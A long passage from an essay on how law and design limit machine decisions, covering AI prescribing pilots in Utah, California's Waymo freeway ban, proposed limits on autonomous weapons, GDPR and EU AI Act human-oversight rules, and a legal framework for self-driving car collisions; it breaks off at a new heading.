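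Scheutz's robot had a list of forbidden actions, so it could do anything its designer had failed to foresee. Nolla's AI can't use an unforeseen treatment, because it is limited to a list of permitted ones. This takes some hard decisions away from it. Isotretinoin, the strongest common acne drug, can cause severe birth defects, and a doctor who considers it for a young woman has to weigh her distress about her skin against a serious risk to a child she might conceive. The AI never faces that choice, because isotretinoin is a capsule and the list contains only treatments applied to the skin. It still has to judge whether the patient has acne, but that is a medical question, and doctors seldom disagree about it for moral reasons.

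The restriction mostly burdens patients with severe acne, who still need an appointment and may lose some time if they try the AI first. The company pays for the reviews and carries the liability. A list of permitted outputs is easy to enforce in software, so this restriction will probably hold. Two months into the pilot, there is not much evidence on whether the AI prescribes well from the list.

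Narrow tasks can also contain more judgement than they appear to. An earlier Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic, only renews existing prescriptions, and JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* reports that it covers a fixed list of 192 medications. But a doctor renewing a prescription has an occasion to ask whether the patient should still be taking the drug. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated or second-best treatment for months or years. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and recommended suspending the pilot immediately.

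### Waymo and the freeways

California imposed its latest restriction on Waymo after narrower ones failed. On 5 November 2026, three of the company's cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Around the same time, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all state freeways.

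KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV imposed the ban because of an "imminent hazard to public safety" from Waymo's cars repeatedly entering zones where people and equipment were at work. The cars had done the same on 18 May, and the DMV noted that the new incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. Waymo told Paoletto (2026) that the incidents near the construction site involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

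Driving into a closure is an error rather than a dilemma, because nobody thinks the cars should have done it. A dilemma may follow a few seconds later. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 67 metres to stop from 65 mph, five times as far as from 25 mph. If it detects the workers too late, it may have to choose between hitting them and hitting a car in the next lane. The ban keeps Waymo's software from having to make that choice on any freeway in California, including the great majority of freeway miles that have no roadworks.

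The ban's breadth makes it burdensome, but also likely to work. Freeways appear on maps and don't move, so engineers can exclude them from a route before the car sets off. A construction closure may move from one night to the next, and the car has to recognise it from cones, signs and arrows. The DMV had first tried to keep Waymo's cars out of the closures alone, and turned to the broader ban after the cars failed to detect them.

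Waymo's passengers now have longer journeys, and not only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The ban may also increase the risk to people who have never used a robotaxi. Freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other American roads, partly because they have no pedestrians or crossings. A robotaxi that takes city streets instead passes more cyclists and parked cars, and so meets more of the small conflicts over risk that are common in ordinary driving. A passenger who drives on the freeway instead of taking a robotaxi adds a human driver, who is more likely to crash. The ban makes construction workers safer, but nobody has published figures that show whether it makes people in general safer.

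### Weapons that attack only machines

A weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention could face much worse decisions. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, the wounded and surrendering soldiers. They also forbid attacks on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule, called proportionality, requires the kind of weighing that defenders of law and custom want to keep away from machines.

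In May 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop these laws, asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and all autonomous weapons that target people. It proposed several limits on the rest, along with human supervision.

| Limit proposed by the ICRC | Decision that the weapon no longer faces |
|---|---|
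| Attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles or tanks | Whether a person is a combatant, or whether a bridge has become a military target |
| Operate only briefly, in a small area and on a small scale | Whether the commander's assessment of the situation is still true |
| Operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | How much harm to civilians an attack is worth |

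John Canning, an engineer at a US Navy research centre, had proposed something similar in 2006. He would let machines target other machines but leave decisions to target people to humans. The weapon could aim at the bow or the arrow, in his image, but not at the archer. The automatic guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles already work roughly like this.

The rule is convincing when the target has nobody in it, and drones have made such targets far more common than in 2006. It is less convincing for a tank, which has a crew, or a rifle, which somebody is holding. A machine that destroys a tank because it is a tank kills the same people as a machine that aims at the crew. Even missile defence can endanger people. During a naval exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. Both crew members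 ejected and survived.

Civilians have the most to gain from these limits, while armed forces that accept them would be at a disadvantage against enemies that don't. Their commanders could not use autonomous weapons against infantry and would have to send soldiers or remotely piloted drones instead.

The rules on landmines are an old precedent for restricting an autonomous weapon to an area. A landmine explodes without anybody deciding that it should. A 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons required armies to fence, mark and monitor fields of long-lasting anti-personnel mines. Many governments thought this too weak, and in 1997 they agreed a separate treaty that bans anti-personnel mines. Fences fall down after armies leave, and most of the people mines kill and injure each year are civilians.

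Talks on autonomous weapons now take place under the same convention, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Before the review conference of November 2026, seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

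Løvold (2026), who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, recounts the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. By about two in the morning, the draft had replaced the promise of a treaty with a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) adds that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while conceding that the glass might be half empty. For now, no treaty imposes the ICRC's limits, although an army can adopt them voluntarily and the general laws of war still apply.

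### When the boundary moves

A restriction protects people only if the machine, or someone watching it, detects when the restriction has been breached. The cars on Route 101 kept heading into a closure that was outside their domain, though the road itself was within it. A system that can't recognise a dangerous situation may be just as bad at recognising that it has left the conditions in which it is safe, since both tasks use the same sensors and software.

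Even if a car notices that it has reached the edge of its domain, it may not be able to stop safely. Engineers expect a Level 4 car to bring itself to a safe condition at that point, usually by pulling over, but on a freeway with no hard shoulder it may have nowhere to do so. Conditions can also change around a car that hasn't driven anywhere unusual. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark, and some of them blocked the road.

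The same thing can happen, with worse results, to a weapon in an area that soldiers have cleared of civilians. Suppose that people wander into the area at random, on average once every ten hours. These numbers are invented, but they show why the ICRC limits duration as well as place. The chance that the area is still empty after t hours is

P(empty) = e^(−t/10)

which is 90% after one hour, 55% after six and 9% after a full day. A commander who launches the weapon at noon can be fairly confident about one o'clock and knows almost nothing about the next morning. Civilians are also less random than this. They come back at night to feed their animals, or all at once when they hear that the fighting has stopped.

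Limiting a weapon to a shorter mission or a smaller area reduces the danger, but it also makes the weapon less useful, which creates pressure to relax the limits. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states accepted the ban on landmines in peacetime, but in 2025 they gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because they feared a Russian attack and thought they might need the mines.

Commercial pressure also works to loosen restrictions, though less visibly. A robotaxi company earns more if its cars can reach the airport by freeway, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the ban a year later was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California. Utah moved from letting AI renew prescriptions to letting it issue new ones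 in the same year that the state's medical board asked the state to stop. The board accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override patient safety. That is a harsh reading of a policy that may also help people who can't get an appointment, but cheaper care and higher profits are both reasons to permit more uses.

### Widening in steps

Defenders of restriction can answer that a domain should grow, as long as evidence supports the expansion. On this view, the regulator starts with a domain in which mistakes do little harm and expands or shrinks it depending on what happens, so nobody has to guess in advance what a machine can handle.

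Utah has written such steps into its agreements. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah's First-in-the-Nation Regulatory Innovation* describes the conditions for Legion, a company that uses AI to renew prescriptions. A physician must check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions have gone to the pharmacy, and must agree on more than 99%. Once they do, the checking drops to a random sample each month. The AI must hand over to a clinician at once if it detects signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks.

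If a system makes a serious error with probability p in each case, the chance that such a stage shows none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest error rate that is still reasonably possible after n cases without a serious error.

| Cases without a serious error | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Legion's first stage) | 1.2% |
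| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Legion's first two stages) | 0.24% |

An undetected error rate of 0.6% may be tolerable if the error is an acne cream that stings, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in 200, so the number of cases in each stage should depend on how bad the worst mistake is. Legion's longer stages are a step in that direction. The calculation also assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that reviewers catch the errors they see. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that in pilots like these human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is true, but reducing review is the purpose of the pilots, because an AI that needs a doctor for every case saves the doctor little time.

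A system's record inside a domain is much weaker evidence of how it will perform outside it. Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are good evidence about the roads on which its cars drove most of them, but the cars still failed at freeway closures. A regulator who wants to add a new kind of road or drug needs evidence from that road or drug, so somebody has to be the first to try the system there. Doctronic's pilot collects such evidence by having clinicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* reports.

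Widening a system's permitted uses in steps also requires an authority that can reverse a step. California removed freeways from the permit within a week of the incident on Route 101, and Utah's agreement with Nolla expires unless the parties extend it. Nobody has a comparable power over weapons. Armies keep their test results secret, enemies change their behaviour to defeat the machine, and no licensing office can overrule an army that has widened its own rules during a war.

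Where such an authority exists, it still has to decide who bears the risk while the evidence is gathered. Nolla's first patients chose to use a new service and had a doctor checking each prescription, whereas the construction workers on Route 101 had no say in whether driverless cars should learn to recognise their cones. It would have been fairer to send the cars past closures with a trained driver at the wheel until they had recognised several thousand in a row. This would have cost Waymo money but exposed the workers to much less risk.

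## Leaving the decision to a human being

In a simple example of reservation, a trained driver sits at the wheel of a driverless car and decides whether it may pass a construction closure. Lawmakers have required something similar for loans, hiring, therapy and police work. The machine can do most of the task, as long as a person makes the decision that matters. This keeps moral judgement with people only if the person really makes the decision and the machine can reach that person in time.

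### Article 22 and a refused loan

The broadest rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved.

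An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand that a human intervene, put their own case and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own safeguards.

The word "solely" looks like a loophole, because a company could pay someone to click "confirm". Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about a woman identified in court papers as OQ. A lender had turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates a score, the probability that a person will repay. It told OQ her score but withheld the details of the calculation, and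 it said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

The CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023) rejected that division of labour. It held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, and the German court had found that banks refuse almost everyone whose score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would owe people in OQ's position no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. Scoring of this kind is therefore forbidden unless one of the exceptions applies.

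The Court thus looked at what the bank's staff do with the score, which is a better test than whether staff are involved. The test is still rough, because the Court didn't specify how often a lender must follow a score before the score counts as the decision, and a careful loan officer might agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

### The AI Act's bans and its oversight duty

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI outright. INNOQ's *Article 5* lists several, including manipulative techniques, social scoring and predictive policing based solely on profiling. Most of these bans are restrictions. Social scoring, for example, would be illegal even if a human approved it. The policing ban is closer to reservation. Police may not rely on a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime, but they may use software to support a human assessment already based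 on facts linked to a crime.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border guards.

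| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* confirms that the last two apply to human oversight. So the Act's oversight duty does not yet bind anyone. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duty was due to cover the listed uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed the date. Systems already on the market by December 2027 will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those meant for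 public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells a hiring system in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duty for years by leaving the system unchanged.

The Act also excludes military systems and leaves cars mostly to vehicle-safety law, so Article 14 will have little effect on weapons or on the case of the boy and the ball.

### Therapy in Illinois

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but not to make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. They remain fully responsible for what the AI produces. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000. The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help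 materials that don't claim to be therapy.

*Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing department, IDFPR, says the Act is meant to protect patients from unregulated and unqualified AI. That is an argument about competence, but the Act gives a company with a very good AI therapist no way to answer it by seeking a licence for the product.

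AI may still draft a treatment plan in Illinois if the therapist reviews and approves it. Since 2025, California has similarly required health insurers to have a licensed clinician, rather than an algorithm, decide that care is medically unnecessary. Both laws specify who must approve the machine's work, but neither can ensure that the person reads it carefully.

### Why a person should decide

Bryson, Johnson and Miller give accountability as the reason for leaving the decision to a human being, and the Illinois Act follows this reasoning by making the therapist answer for the software. A second reason is dignity. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal commentary, describes the article as protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision". This reason doesn't depend on accuracy, because a prisoner denied parole by a computer may object that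 nobody listened to him even if the computer was right. But he could make the same complaint about an official who approved the computer's answer after only glancing at it.

The legal scholar Ben Green discusses a third reason, legitimacy, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Judges, police officers and social workers get part of their authority from being able to respond to the person in front of them, whereas an algorithm applies rules that somebody set in advance. That description of algorithms fits language models less well, because they can take account of circumstances that nobody listed, but they still hold no public office.

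Catholic World News' *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight. He added that giving AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

AI company leaders quarrelled over the same question in November, after Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they favoured keeping humans in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, and said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

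### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

All these reasons assume that the person does more than sign off on the decision. Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms to see what they require of people. The least demanding restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, as the GDPR does. Others emphasise that officials remain free to depart from the algorithm's advice. The strictest require "meaningful" human review, as Washington State does for some uses of facial recognition.

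Green then compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people can't reliably do any of the things the policies require. For example, in an experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Yiling Chen gave participants the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial gap in the participants' decisions.

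More recent experiments give a mixed picture. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, identified something on their own, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of trials (143 times) and the cadets in 3.9% (20 times). Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they made this mistake. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but seemed no readier to accept good advice. The experiment did not test whether people notice something the AI has missed altogether, which is often what an overseer most needs to do.

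The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a larger randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Corrections normally take extra effort in real oversight too. A therapist, for example, can approve a draft plan with one click but needs half an hour to write a different one.

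Whether review reduces errors depends on both kinds of mistake. Let e be the machine's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a reviewer corrects half the machine's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers. These figures are invented.

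| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 1% | 3.5% |

The human reviewer greatly improves a bad machine's decisions but makes a good machine's decisions worse. Accuracy is therefore a weak reason to keep a human in charge of a very good system, unless the human is especially likely to catch the worst errors. A reviewer who spoils a few routine loan decisions but stops a disastrous one may still be worth having. If accuracy were the only reason for human review, reviewers would also disappear as machines improved, so people who value review for the sake of dignity or legitimacy should say openly that they would accept some extra errors to keep it.

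### The moral crumple zone

Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight can make a bad algorithm look acceptable, while the vendor and the agency shift the blame onto a low-level employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such an employee a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its makers.

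In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The person behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

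Vasquez bore some blame, since watching the road was her job. But Uber had one person watch the road for hours while a computer drove, and people are bad at that. The SCHUFA ruling instead shifts responsibility to the company that controls the calculation, which gives some protection to loan officers as well as borrowers.

### The school in Minab

A strike at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026 killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

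No one has publicly established what part, if any, Maven played in choosing the school. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) draws on press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know whether Claude had any role in the strike.

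The pace of the campaign doesn't prove that nobody checked the targets. At 15 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets takes 250 hours, which an army could finish in a day by keeping 11 officers on duty around the clock. At an hour per target, it would need 42 on duty, which is still feasible. It matters more whether the officers could learn anything that wasn't already in the system's output. If the officials are right about outdated intelligence, a second officer who read the same file would have approved the same target.

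*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out two conditions for human control, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons. Tracing means that investigators can follow the behaviour back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. An officer's signature on a target list shows who approved a strike, but not whether the officer knew who was in the building. Unlike the autonomous weapons that the Red Cross wants to restrict, a system that only recommends targets can meet every demand for a human decision and still leave the human badly informed.

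### A patient in pain and no supervisor

By Amodei's account, a person made the final decision in Minab. Scheutz's care robot must consult a supervisor before it gives its patient a painkiller, but it can't reach one. Scheutz thinks a human carer's choice would depend on how bad the pain is, how much empathy the carer has, and whether they are willing to ignore strict orders and can justify doing so afterwards.

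The example is persuasive largely because it assumes the robot is right that the drug is harmless. The supervisor is there because robots can be wrong about that. If the patient took a full dose of paracetamol during the night and forgot to mention it, a robot that gave her more out of compassion could damage her liver. If the robot can tell when a dose is safe, there was no need to reserve the decision for a supervisor. Doctors already handle this problem by prescribing drugs for nurses to give "as needed", with a fixed dose and a daily maximum. The robot could follow the same kind of prescription while the supervisor is out of reach. This would not resolve the case of a patient who has already had the maximum and is still in agony.

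A backup connection would also help. If the home internet is down 1% of the time, the robot is cut off for about 88 hours a year. If the robot also has a mobile connection that is down 1% of the time, and the two fail independently, it is cut off for only about 53 minutes a year. But they may not fail independently, because one storm or power cut can take out both.

The care robot also has no harmless way to wait, because stopping leaves its patient in pain. A car that is unsure what to do can usually stop, though this sometimes causes harm too.

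### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a human before it goes. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was much smaller.

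Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that once a car has asked for confirmation, it waits until someone answers. The cars had few problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer from which they could not proceed without outside help.

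The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car. Waymo says that ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour caused some stops, and that over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

The city's account shows how the waiting affected other people. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold, including one call of 53 minutes. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two incidents. The agency admits it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut.

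Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, who saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. A simple calculation supports his view. To avoid a growing backlog, a company needs as many people as the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes to answer. If 800 cars each ask for help once every half hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 14 people are enough. If a blackout makes each car ask every two minutes, the company needs 200. These rates are invented, but Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars the following February.

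A company can share one assistant between 43 cars because the cars usually need help at different times. In a blackout or an earthquake, they need help at the same time and may not have a working connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports on a power cut that also knocked out mobile networks.

### Time, information, authority and enough people

Some decisions leave no time to consult a human. Waymo puts the typical delay on its connection to American assistants at 150 milliseconds each way. A car travelling at 25 mph covers over 3 metres during a round trip, and about 17 more if the assistant takes a second and a half to understand the scene and respond. The car could have stopped in 13.4 metres by braking on its own. So a remote assistant cannot decide in time whether to hit the boy or the parked car, and Waymo doesn't use its assistants for that.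 They respond to requests from the car, which may reject their advice.

Besides more time, the person needs information from outside the machine. A bank employee who sees only a score has no grounds for disagreeing with it, but one who can telephone the applicant might discover that an unpaid bill behind the score belonged to somebody else. An employer can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting errors for them to find, as airports do when they add fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

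Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override the system, but a loan officer who has to explain every override to a manager, and never has to explain agreeing with the system, will soon learn to agree with it. Seattle's fire department deals with this by not penalising dispatchers who ignore their software's prompts. Reviewers also need enough colleagues to handle the busiest hour of the year, which is expensive because most of them will have little to do the rest of the time.

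Green would require government agencies to show evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and would let the public review that evidence and approve or reject the plan. San Francisco's transport agency similarly asks robotaxi companies to have emergency plans, test them in exercises with the city, and expand them as their fleets grow. Such tests would be more useful than merely requiring a person somewhere in the process, because a drill with 800 cars would probably have revealed the backlog before it held up an ambulance.

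Waymo has since reduced how often its cars request human help. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo manager explains that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional power cut, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In that situation, the cars now follow a rule that people wrote beforehand instead of relying on a human decision at the time.

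## Letting the law fix the answer in advance

Most people agree on how a car should cross a junction when the traffic lights are out, so a rule for that is fairly easy to write. They disagree about whom a car should hit when it can't stop in time, but D'Amato and colleagues think that American law already answers this question, and that engineers can program the answer into a car with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate".

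### Driving as a social contract

Social contract theories explain people's duties as terms they have agreed on, or would agree on, for living together. D'Amato and colleagues treat driving as a contract of this kind, with terms found in the traffic code, other state laws, court rulings and the standard instructions judges give to juries. In their view, these terms express the ethical principles that society considers important on the road, so a car that keeps to the contract meets its ethical obligations as well as its legal ones. The contract does not require a driver to work out which crash would be least bad for society as a whole.

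Court rulings add detail to the traffic code. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stay in their lane as nearly as practical. In 2016 the state's highest criminal court held that a driver may leave the lane, if this is prudent, to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed out of a bike lane. But such a ruling binds only the courts of one state, and few traffic violations reach an appeals court.

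D'Amato and colleagues condense the contract into four principles:

- Principle 0: The car keeps a strict duty of care to every road user. It may not breach its duty to one of them to resolve a conflict with another.
- Principle 1: The car may break the traffic code if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the code would do more harm, and breaking it breaches no duty to anyone else.
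- Principle 2A: In all other situations, the car obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- Principle 2B: Where a traffic rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the manoeuvre that keeps traffic moving, provided that this creates no unreasonable risk.

Under Principle 2A, the car may not exceed the speed limit to change lanes, even though human drivers often do. Under Principle 2B, it may treat a double-parked van as an obstruction and cross into the opposite lane to pass it when this is reasonably safe.

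### The necessity defence

Principle 1 relies on the necessity defence, which a defendant can use only by admitting to the breach. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". Florida's standard instructions tell juries to check six conditions:

1. The defendant reasonably believed that there was a danger or emergency, and had not caused it intentionally.
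2. It threatened significant harm to the defendant or somebody else.
3. The harm was real and about to happen.
4. The defendant had no reasonable way to avoid it except by breaking the law.
5. The defendant broke the law in order to avoid it.
6. The harm avoided outweighs the harm caused.

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a driverless car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, and the car can't avoid hitting her by braking alone. If the opposite lane is empty, the car may cross the line, because that hurts nobody. If its sensors can't detect whether the lane is empty, a court might call the same manoeuvre negligent.

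The defence might not apply if the car's own mistake caused the emergency. D'Amato and colleagues think the car should cross the line anyway, because saving the pedestrian is still the ethical thing to do, even if the company is later found at fault.

The sixth condition seems to leave room for the car to count victims. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this by treating any collision as a harm, regardless of severity, and forbidding the car to cause a new one. The car then only has to predict whether there will be a collision, not how badly it will hurt people.

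### Three envelopes around the car

To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues define three zones around the car, which they call envelopes. The envelopes can change size with speed, weather and the kind of road user nearby.

| Envelope | Where its boundary lies | What it means if someone enters |
|---|---|---|
| Ride comfort | Furthest out, and partly a matter of the brand's driving style | The car may have to brake or turn uncomfortably |
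| Duty of care | The smallest distance that reasonable care allows | Someone has breached a duty, but there may be no crash |
| Collision | At the car's surface, plus a margin for sensor error | A collision is happening or imminent, so Principle 1 may apply |

The planning software looks about ten seconds ahead. When it predicts a collision with a person or object, called the *imminent hazard*, it works through these options in order and takes the first one that is possible:

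1. Avoid the collision, keep everyone outside the duty of care envelope and obey the traffic code.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but let the imminent hazard come inside the envelope.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, if the car can then return to obeying it or reach a safe state.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to make the collision less severe, and end in a safe state.

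The car must keep everyone except the imminent hazard outside its duty of care envelope at every step. So if the pedestrian steps out when another car is coming the other way, the driverless car stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can and hits her.

The size of the envelope can therefore decide whether somebody dies. Suppose the car could save the pedestrian by passing an oncoming cyclist with one metre to spare. An envelope of 0.8 metres would allow this, but with an envelope of 1.5 metres the car would have to hit the pedestrian, even though the cyclist would only have been frightened. D'Amato and colleagues warn against making the envelope too large, which is one reason they don't simply adopt the larger safe distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety.

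### Why the car may not hit one bystander to save five people

In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explains the ban on swerving into other people by asking who created the conflict. If a cyclist rides into the car's path, the car should do everything it physically can to avoid him "without dragging anybody else into it". The ban would hold even if five cyclists were in the way. The driver in the next lane has obeyed the rules and can reasonably expect to travel safely. Gerdes adds that nobody can predict the injuries from a crash well enough to compare them.

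This is persuasive when the five people caused the danger. But D'Amato and colleagues also use the term "imminent hazard" when the car itself has failed, so the people it describes need not be at fault. If the car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a pedestrian crossing, those five are the imminent hazard, and the car may not swerve into one person on the pavement to save them. All six have obeyed the rules, so the ban needs a different justification in this case.

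D'Amato and colleagues argue that people have rights that a greater total benefit can't override. They cite the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who gave the trolley problem its name. But Thomson only partly supports their argument, because she also thought that a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. She was puzzled about why this seems acceptable when pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley does not. Swerving a car is more like turning the trolley, since it redirects an existing threat.

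A simpler defence is that the rule is predictable. A pedestrian who stays on the pavement knows that no car will steer towards her to avoid people in the road, however many there are. Everyone who walks benefits from knowing this, even though the rule will occasionally lead to more deaths.

### The hijacked plane

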